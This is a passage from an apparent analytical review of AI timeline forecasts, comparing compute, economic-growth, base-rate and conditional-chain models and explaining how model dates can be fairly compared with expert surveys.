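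### The update of November 2026

The latest change followed a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

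Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the project had published in April 2025. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

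Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind this shift. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report as proprietary. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and these scores may improve faster than the ability to do open-ended research. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, even though he thinks forecasters should have expected the acceleration months earlier.

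### What would put these dates after 2050

Suppose effective computation starts at 10²⁷ operations in 2025, as in the invented case, and keeps growing by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The median date would then be 2050 only if transformative AI required about 10⁵⁵ operations on average, which is more than the highest of Cotra's anchors. Anyone who uses a compute model to defend a date after 2050 has to argue that growth will slow, or that something other than computation will delay AI.

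Growth in computation will probably slow. METR's simpler model already includes a slowdown, with the yearly increase falling from 2.6-fold to 1.25-fold by 2058 as developers run into limits on money, chips and electricity. The model still reaches its threshold in 2032 because most of the growth comes before then. If AI turned out to need much more computation than Kwa assumes, the model would reach the threshold during the slow period, when each further tenfold increase takes far longer.

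Forecasters who use these models still give some probability to late dates. In December 2025 Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 90th percentile was 2085, which leaves a 10% chance of a later date or none at all. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Both forecasts predate the update of November 2026. Since August the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any delay from governments or companies that choose to slow down.

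## Models based on economic growth, historical base rates and chains of conditions

Compute models project how much compute AI developers can afford. Forecasts based on economic growth, how long earlier technologies took, or a chain of conditions that must all be met usually give later dates. Epoch AI reviewed three models that rely only on broad historical patterns. They put the chance of TAI by 2100 at 15% to 21%, compared with 78% for biological anchors. According to Epoch AI, these models assign a lot of probability to dates several centuries away, most likely because AI might need several unforeseen breakthroughs.

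The same methods can also give early dates. Some growth equations reach infinity within two years, and one base-rate model gives nearly four times the near-term probability if it measures past effort in computing power instead of calendar years.

### Nordhaus's growth model

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus (2017) asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether better computers could make economic growth accelerate without limit. He calls this acceleration the Singularity and dates it to the year in which the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year. The 2017 paper is a revision of a 2015 working paper, and the work became a journal article in 2021.

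Whether faster computers produce such growth depends on how easily information can replace the other things that production requires. A bakery with free computing, for example, still needs flour, ovens and someone to deliver the bread.

In Nordhaus's model, firms produce output Y with labour L and information capital K, whose productivity A rises at a constant rate h. Output then grows at the rate

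g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

where α is capital's share of national income if markets are competitive. The future of α depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows no faster than the labour force. If σ is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth is steady.

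If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output becomes proportional to A × K. With a savings rate s, a depreciation rate δ and a constant c, growth approaches

g(Y) = h − δ + scA

Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate eventually grows exponentially too. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft's crew, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit that pilots place on output.

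He simulated an economy with constant labour, h at 10% a year and σ at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus also considered whether growth could accelerate because consumers spend more of their income on whatever is getting cheaper fastest. In US data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012, the kinds whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending slightly. This slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1% a year.

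### The six tests and the year 2100

Nordhaus worked out what signs should appear in US data if the economy were heading for the Singularity, and added a check for errors in measuring productivity.

| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour (σ above 1) | σ close to 1, on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
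| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

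Nordhaus took his dates from the two positive tests. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The US share was roughly 40% in 2015 and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 85 years, in 2100. He found that fitting the trend to different periods moved that date by up to 20 years either way. Information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80%. He concluded that the Singularity is not near, but gave no probability for any year.

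A straight line is a crude projection, because in his model the path of capital's share (α) depends on σ. In the standard formula for a constant elasticity, α/(1 − α) is proportional to effective capital per worker (AK/L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If capital's share goes from 40% to 80%, α/(1 − α) becomes six times as large. The table shows how much AK/L would have to grow for that to happen, and how long it would take at an assumed 10% a year.

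| σ | Growth required | Years | Date, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 94 | 2109 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 56 | 2071 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 38 | 2053 |
| 1 or less | not possible | – | never |

These dates range from 2053 to never, depending on the one quantity that Nordhaus's data could not determine. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, which discusses the 2015 draft, puts the best estimate of σ below 1 and notes that the draft's model is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity.

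### Whether economic data lag behind capability

More recent data look much like Nordhaus's. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of his tests within a set of 12 indicators. In July 2026 it found no break in productivity growth and no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated the rise in capital's share of income as strong evidence, but this rating is generous because the lab compares each indicator with a range of values simulated as if its trend had gone flat after 2010. An indicator can therefore score well just by continuing to rise at its old pace.

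The lab dropped the test of capital relative to output because the ratio could fall as the economy transforms. Each machine would produce more, so output could outgrow the stock of machines. In Nordhaus's own equation, output per unit of capital rises with A unless statisticians fully adjust capital for its quality. The test's negative result is therefore weak evidence against an approaching Singularity.

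A more general objection is that economic data may lag behind what AI can do. When firms adopt a new technology, they first spend on training, software and reorganisation, and the extra output comes later. Economists call this dip and recovery in measured productivity a J-curve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one expert's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the curve. One good year is weak evidence, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still rated productivity growth as neutral five months later.

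This lag is a serious problem for forecasts of HLMI, but less so for TAI, whose definition includes the effect on society. Even for TAI, slow growth today is a poor guide to when it will arrive. In Nordhaus's simulation, most of the acceleration comes late, so an economist looking at the early decades would see little sign of it.

Investment may give an earlier signal, because firms spend before they earn. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms, which was $380 billion in 2025 and which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In their model, the spending makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. That estimate reflects what the firms expect, and firms have overinvested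 in new technologies before. A 2.7-fold gain in one sector would also fall far short of TAI.

Growth theory doesn't always lead to late dates or scepticism. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* considers a theory in which automation lets capital and technology generate accelerating growth without more workers. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". It also weighs the objections that growth of 30% a year has never happened and that a few tasks machines can't do might limit growth.

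### Extending revenue instead of income shares

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) is one of the best-known recent arguments for later dates. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work. He notes that extrapolating the trend in labour's share of the US economy would give a century or longer, much like Nordhaus's trend in capital's share. He prefers to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because it covers most buyers and the company publishes it every quarter.

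Erdil's threshold is the amount the world pays for work that people can do from home. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do remotely account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach this level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown almost linearly, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

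Erdil considers both extremes unrealistic and expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. He cites internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. His claim that any slowdown at all would lead to multi-decade timelines is too strong. If Nvidia needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year, all seven would take about 26 years if the growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, but only about ten years if it fell by 10%.

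| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |

Of these cases, only the 30% fall puts the date after 2050, and only barely. The argument for a late date therefore depends on the size of the slowdown, and one comparison with the internet boom isn't enough to establish that.

Erdil also doubts that AI could speed up its own development just by improving software, because researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. He gave a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would accelerate tenfold within a decade without much more computing power. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence of some acceleration, but far less than tenfold.

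His dates depend heavily on which event he is forecasting. According to *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast*, his median for US economic growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after his median for remote work. In an earlier online discussion, *AI Timelines*, he gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 years for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo. By April 2025 he had halved his estimate, and his forecast was treated as the case for long timelines even though it fell before 2050.

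### Base rates and the years since 1956

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), who later built the Full Takeoff Model, asks what chance a person should give AGI by a given year if they know almost nothing about AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort went into the research and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

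The classic tool for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years, which is implausibly high for a difficult research project.

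Davidson therefore chooses the first-trial probability separately. If it is 1/N, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how far each failure lowers the estimate. He favours v = 1 and N = 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364.

The probability that AGI does not arrive in the next m years is then 363/(363 + m). For the 16 years to 2036 this is 363/379, or 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI. The chance rises to 18% by 2100 and reaches 50% only after 363 years, in 2383.

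The value of 1/300 comes from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the search for AGI. Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he reaches a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The data on mathematical conjectures are better and give about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year, but he doubts that conjectures resemble AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything between 1/1000 and 1/100.

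The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. With his central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if trials measure researchers' working time, and 15% if they measure computing power. Spending on AI was growing quickly, so the last two definitions put many more trials in the years to 2036. His overall estimates combine these versions and include some probability that AGI is impossible.

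| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on computing-power trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The median is beyond 2100 even with the high settings. But Davidson offers these figures as a starting point that people should update with other evidence, so the late median is not his forecast. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version counts each of the six years since 2020 as another failure and lowers the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The calculation takes no account of ChatGPT or anything that followed it. Davidson grants that for some people, evidence about how close AI is to AGI is the most important evidence.

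A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the method, calls the method useless because research has no clear-cut first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson's approach partly avoids this problem because a forecaster can instead choose the chance of success over the first 20 years, say 10%, and work backwards. The forecaster still has to judge what that chance should be, but the results are nearly the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

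The other two models in Epoch AI's group give late dates for similar reasons. One estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, then assumes that new ones keep arriving at a steady rate. Epoch AI reports a median after the year 3000 for this model. The date would be earlier if more researchers, or AI itself, sped up discovery. The other model counts how many times the economy doubled between past changes in the mode of production, such as the shift to industry, and gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050. There have been only a handful of such changes, and AI need not cause the next one.

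### Multiplying the conditions

A forecaster can also list everything that must happen before AI transforms the economy and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. They set a demanding standard, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and to be deployed at scale by 2043.

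| Condition | Probability, given the ones above |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
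| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The last five conditions have a joint probability of 38%, so ruling out wars, regulation and other disruptions would raise the total only to about 1.1%. The running cost is the most restrictive condition. If it were certain to fall far enough, the total would be 2.5%.

That condition depends on how much computing AI needs to match a person, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate from the brain. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, whereas Nordhaus uses 10¹⁸ and Erdil 10¹⁵. They also estimate that 2023 computer hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. Erdil's figure would close that gap, so someone who accepts it should give the third condition much more than 16%.

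The main objection to the method is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and people find that hard to imagine. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of ten steps has a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard to achieve, and each step has a 95% chance if it is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 30%. Success at the early steps is evidence that AI is easy to achieve, so the forecaster should give the later steps far more than 60%.

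Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say they used conditional probabilities. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also has a higher risk of war and regulation. This defence is reasonable, since some of the links between steps do lower the total. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result, and readers cannot check whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted enough. The ten conditions would need a geometric mean of about 79% to reach a total of 10%, and theirs is 58%.

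Even if the 0.4% probability by 2043 is right, it doesn't determine a median date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is likely eventually and expect much higher probabilities after 2043. Someone could accept their figure and still put the median soon after 2050.

One model uses a chain of conditions to produce a full probability distribution for when whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in full detail, will arrive. It estimates separate dates for sufficient hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, and takes the latest as the arrival date. Epoch AI gives the median as 2064 and notes that the model treats the four conditions as independent, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. Allowing for that would make the date earlier. Emulation is only one route to TAI, so the date is at best an estimate of the latest TAI would arrive if other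 methods fail.

### Growth that reaches infinity

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates for ever but output is finite in every year. Models with a finite-time singularity reach infinity on a particular date. Ord's equation for AI that does all its own research is one of them if computing power stays constant. With ε for λ − β and the constant terms combined as c, it becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

If ε is positive, A becomes infinite after 1/(εg) months, where g is the initial growth rate. Modellers treat that date as the point where the equation stops applying.

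Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* how much the date depends on the definition of "doubling time", which can mean several things when growth is accelerating. They start with software quality that doubles every 4.5 months and set ε at 0.39, based on estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| How the 4.5 months set the starting growth rate | Months until infinity |
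|---|---|
| The rate is 1/4.5, or 22% a month | 11.54 |
| The rate is ln 2/4.5, or 15.4% a month | 16.65 |
| The first doubling really takes 4.5 months | 19.00 |

With a starting rate of 15.4%, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, because growth speeds up along the way. For the first doubling to take exactly 4.5 months, the starting rate has to be lower, and the model then reaches infinity later, at 19 months. The feedback law is the same in all three cases, but the longest time to infinity is 65% longer than the shortest. Li and colleagues say their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

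The value of ε matters far more. At a starting rate of 15.4% a month, lowering ε from 0.39 to 0.02 moves the date from 17 months away to 27 years away, which is after 2050. The 0.39 comes from estimates of 1.40 for λ, the returns to research labour, and 1.01 for β, but Ord caps λ at 1. With that cap and the same β, ε would be −0.01 and there would be no singularity, though the two papers may not measure research labour in the same way.

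Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times, so their model gives a distribution of dates instead of a single one. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, even if every parameter is known. Their work also supports Ord's objection to such dates, because any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, however short, keeps the model from reaching infinity.

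Researchers have fitted similar curves to long historical records. David Roodman's model extends the acceleration in past economic growth and allows for random shocks. In the online discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objects that periods of slow growth tend to persist, and estimates that allowing for the current slow period would delay the date such a model gives by at least 20 to 40 years. They also suggest that population growth may have driven the past acceleration and will not do so again.

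The best-known date of this kind comes from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. On their curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began to slow within about a decade of the paper.

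## How a model's date is compared with expert judgement

Dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to after the year 3000 in published models, and from 2040 to 2164 in surveys of AI researchers. With so many dates, a modeller can nearly always find an expert forecast close to the model's date. The match supports the model only if both dates refer to the same event, rest on similar assumptions and information, and could have turned out far apart.

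### The matching procedure

A fair comparison takes six steps.

1. Match the event. Write down what must happen for each forecast to come true, using the source's definition and not just its label.
2. Match the stage. Check whether each forecast dates the year when a system becomes feasible, when people deploy it or when it changes the economy.
3. Match the conditions. Make both forecasts unconditional, or make both depend on the same assumption, such as arrival before 2100.
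4. Align the information. Pair the model with a survey from about the time when the modeller chose the inputs, or rerun the model with newer inputs.
5. Compare whole distributions. Two curves can cross at 50% and be far apart everywhere else.
6. Record in advance what would count as disagreement. Choose the survey question and the largest acceptable gap before looking at the answers.

Often no survey asks about the modeller's exact event, but a survey about a related event can still limit the date if one event must come before the other. If machines can't meet a hard standard before they meet an easier one, the hard standard can't be more likely than the easier one to have been met by any given year. Consistent respondents will therefore give a median date for the easier standard that is no later than their median date for the hard one.

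### The year 2052 against two survey dates

Cotra's biological anchors model estimates when a developer will be able to afford the computation for training transformative AI. Its median of 2052 is five years later than the 2023 survey's HLMI date (2047) and 64 years earlier than its FAOL date (2116). The survey could therefore be cited for or against the model, depending on which date is used.

Neither survey question is about TAI, the event Cotra forecasts. In a passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra calls HLMI a stronger condition, because machines could transform the world by complementing human workers without beating them at everything. If she is right, respondents who give even odds of HLMI by 2047 should give even odds of TAI by 2047 or earlier. The model's date would then be at least five years later than the experts' date, and perhaps much later.

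The dates also refer to somewhat different stages. The model estimates when the computation will become affordable, the survey forecasts concern when the technology will be feasible, and TAI is defined by its effects. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI within a few years, because data, safety testing or regulation could delay it after the computation became affordable. She expected it to understate the chance by about 2075, because developers would probably have found a different route by then. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she couldn't tell which error would be larger, so she used the model's output as a rough estimate for TAI itself. The year 2052 falls within that range, but reading it as an arrival date depends on her judgement that the two errors roughly cancel.

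The model's conditions are easier to match with the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than with the one on full automation of labor (FAOL). Only the HLMI question ruled out major disruptions to science, and extending trends, as the model does, builds in much the same assumption.

A mismatch in conditions can reverse the order of two dates. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The model's median without that assumption is 2052, two years later than the panel's. The model gives a 78% chance of arrival by 2100, so with the assumption its median is the year its curve reaches half of that, 39%. That year is about 2046, four years earlier than the panel's.

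The model and the surveys also date from different years. Cotra built the model in 2020, when the most recent large survey, from 2019, gave 2060. In the summer of 2022 she moved her personal forecast to 2040, while AI Impacts' respondents still said 2060, a gap of 20 years. The five-year gap appears only in a comparison of the 2020 model with a 2023 survey. By December 2024 the survey's HLMI date was 2042, ten years earlier than the model's unchanged date.

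Comparing whole distributions changes the picture again. The table uses the figures from Epoch AI's review of forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model (2020) | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| HLMI, 2022 survey | 12% | 40% | 74% |

The model's median is closer to the 2023 HLMI date than to the 2022 one. But the 2022 curve stays within seven percentage points of the model in all three years, while the 2023 respondents gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, twice the model's figure for that year. Comparing only the medians would hide this difference, which matters to someone planning for the next decade. The FAOL curve is much further from the model, reaching only 20% by 2051, when the model is close to 50%.

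Different ways of analysing the 2023 answers give even odds in 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073, 2110 and 2116. If a modeller counted any expert date within ten years as a match, any model date from 2030 to 2083, or from 2100 to 2126, would match at least one of these dates. A stricter rule would name one question and allow a difference of at most 15 percentage points in the probability for 2050. Under that rule, Cotra's model disagrees with the 2023 FAOL forecast and agrees with the 2022 HLMI forecast, although the model and the HLMI forecast give probabilities for different events.

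### Epoch AI's weighted comparison

Epoch AI compared model forecasts with judgement forecasts more systematically in 2023. It collected five of each and asked eight members of its team how much they trusted each one. The team weighted each model by how likely its assumptions and methods were to be essentially right, and each judgement forecast by how likely the forecasters were to be well calibrated on this question.

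| Weighted average | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Five judgement forecasts | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

On these averages, the models' date of 2089 is 44 years later than the date from judgement. No single model produces 2089, which comes from averaging Cotra's model, given half of the weight, with four others that mostly put the median after 2100. One team member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight. Applying that member's weights to the models' published probabilities gives a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median around 2066. Another member gave Cotra's model 14%, and those weights give a 16% chance by 2050 and a median after 2100. The size of the gap between models and judgement therefore depends heavily on whose weights are used.

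The judgement average also gives little weight to what people usually mean by expert opinion. AI Impacts' 2022 survey received 8% of the weight, the least of the five forecasts, partly because of doubts about its method. The Samotsvety forecasters received 40% and Metaculus 23%. The remaining 29% went to the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky, who both drew on biological anchors.

Epoch AI labels every probability in its table "TAI/AGI", but the label covers several different events: the affordability of computation, the emulation of a human brain, a new mode of economic production, a Turing test against a strong opponent, and machines that beat people at every task. Epoch AI warns readers about these differences but doesn't adjust for them. Some of the 44-year gap may therefore reflect different events, although nobody can say how much without forecasts of the same event from both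 models and experts.

Models and expert judgement can also be expected to give different dates even for the same event. Epoch AI describes its models as tools for forming an initial view, and judgement forecasts as the views people hold after considering everything, including the models. People who had seen recent progress could reasonably give earlier dates than a model based on the history of technology. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters rejected the models' methods or accepted them but used different inputs.

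### Unlike events in the same list

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for avoiding severe harm from AGI. It lists forecasts made since 1970 to argue that a wide range of dates is plausible, including some before 2030. The list includes Cotra's dates of 2052 and 2040, 2043 from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, and survey dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The paper states most of the definitions and uses the list to show uncertainty, which requires less careful matching of definitions than a claim that the forecasts agree.

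Still, Shah and colleagues need forecasts of the system they are preparing for, which they define as one that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. None of the forecasts they list uses that definition. They present Metaculus's October 2024 forecast, an 80% chance that a machine would pass a particular Turing test by 2029, as the best example of support for early dates. In that test, three judges each hold two-hour interviews with the machine and three people, and the machine passes if it fools two of the judges. A system could pass and still be a poor engineer or lawyer. Shah and colleagues say the definitions differ "slightly", which understates the difference between a conversation test and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They also leave out the survey's dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which would have widened their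 range and strengthened their argument for uncertainty.

Sarma and colleagues compare how dates have moved, which avoids part of the problem of differing definitions. They report that Metaculus's AGI date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, that newer data moved the dates from compute models to around 2030, and that both of AI Impacts' survey dates became earlier in 2023. Because they compare each forecast with an earlier version of itself, a constant difference in definitions cancels out. For example, if Metaculus's tests would always be passed ten years before HLMI is reached, that gap doesn't affect the change in either date.

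Changes in forecast dates can be compared only if the definition behind each date stays the same. Cotra's move to 2040, for example, came partly from a lower threshold for TAI. Even when dates move in the same direction, that is weak evidence about what the date should be. The HLMI and FAOL dates were 69 years apart even after both had moved. Sarma and colleagues treat the shared direction as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent, but that assumption needs to be checked separately.

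The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make the least careful use of such a list in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They define TAI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, which would fully automate labour if the machines were put to use. They then give five calendar years as "expected arrival dates of TAI" to support their claim of a growing consensus that TAI is approaching fast.

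| Year listed | Where it comes from | What that source dated |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | *AI 2027* and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner | AI that can take over AI research |
| 2032 | Metaculus in April 2026 | A system that passes a set of tests |
| 2033 | The Direct Approach | Enough computation to train a close imitator of human researchers |
| 2040 | Cotra's update of 2022 | AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's |
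| 2047 | The 2023 survey | HLMI |

Only the event in the survey comes close to Growiec and Prettner's definition of transformative AI (TAI). They set a somewhat higher threshold for TAI than for AGI, yet they use Metaculus's AGI date without adjusting it. They also attribute 2040 to the biological anchors model, although that date was Cotra's personal forecast.

Growiec and Prettner's most important omission is the survey's date for the full automation of labour (FAOL). Their definition ends with FAOL, and the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of it by 2116. Including that date would widen the range from 20 years to 89 and make it hard to speak of a consensus. Growiec and Prettner may have good reasons to prefer the HLMI question, but they don't give any. They do note that timelines are uncertain and cite Allyn-Feuer and Sanders as a counterargument.

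### Tournament forecasts as inputs to Cotra's model

One way to find out why a model's date differs from that of a group of forecasters is to put the forecasters' beliefs into the model, since comparing the published dates can't show the reason. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute did this with forecasts from its 2022 tournament. In the tournament, 31 or 32 superforecasters answered questions about the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training. The institute converted their median answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

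| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

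The largest disagreement is about spending. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, which would put the most expensive training run in 2050 at about $300 million. Cotra instead estimated what a leading company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model. She considered the company's cash, how much it could borrow against its market value, and the share of a project's budget that would go to the final training run, and arrived at about $100 billion by 2040.

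At constant growth rates, Cotra's figures for price and spending would buy about five orders of magnitude more computation in 2050 than the superforecasters' figures. Roughly two of the five come from different starting points and three from the superforecasters' slower growth rates. The superforecasters also expect faster algorithmic progress, which offsets between one and two and a half orders of magnitude of the gap. This rough calculation is simpler than the actual model, in which spending growth slows as spending approaches a limit of 1% of national output.

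The tournament's questions didn't exactly match Cotra's inputs. Forecasters predicted the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. She also allowed for gains specific to machine learning, such as calculating with less precise numbers, which the price question didn't cover. The question about algorithms covered only image recognition up to 2030, and the exercise extended the answer to 2100. Progress is probably faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on everything a transformative model must do. To correct for this, Hadshar tested lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, which made little difference to the results.

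The model gave these probabilities that the required computation would be affordable.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' fast case | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' slow case | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar's companion article on the tournament gives 61% by 2100 and a median of about 2080. A straight line from the model's output of about 35% by 2070 to 60% by 2100 reaches 50% in 2088, so a median of 2090 fits better than 2080.

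For the fast case, the institute used the superforecasters' 5th percentile for hardware costs and their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress. For the slow case, it used the opposite percentiles. Hadshar treats the range between the two cases as a 90% interval for the median estimate. But all three inputs are unlikely to reach their extremes together unless they are strongly linked, so the range is probably wider than a 90% interval for those inputs. The range also leaves out uncertainty about inputs that the exercise didn't change.

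### Why a close match here tests coherence

In the tournament, the same superforecasters directly estimated a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would do so by 2100. The model's probability is close to theirs for 2050 and about 14 percentage points lower for 2100.

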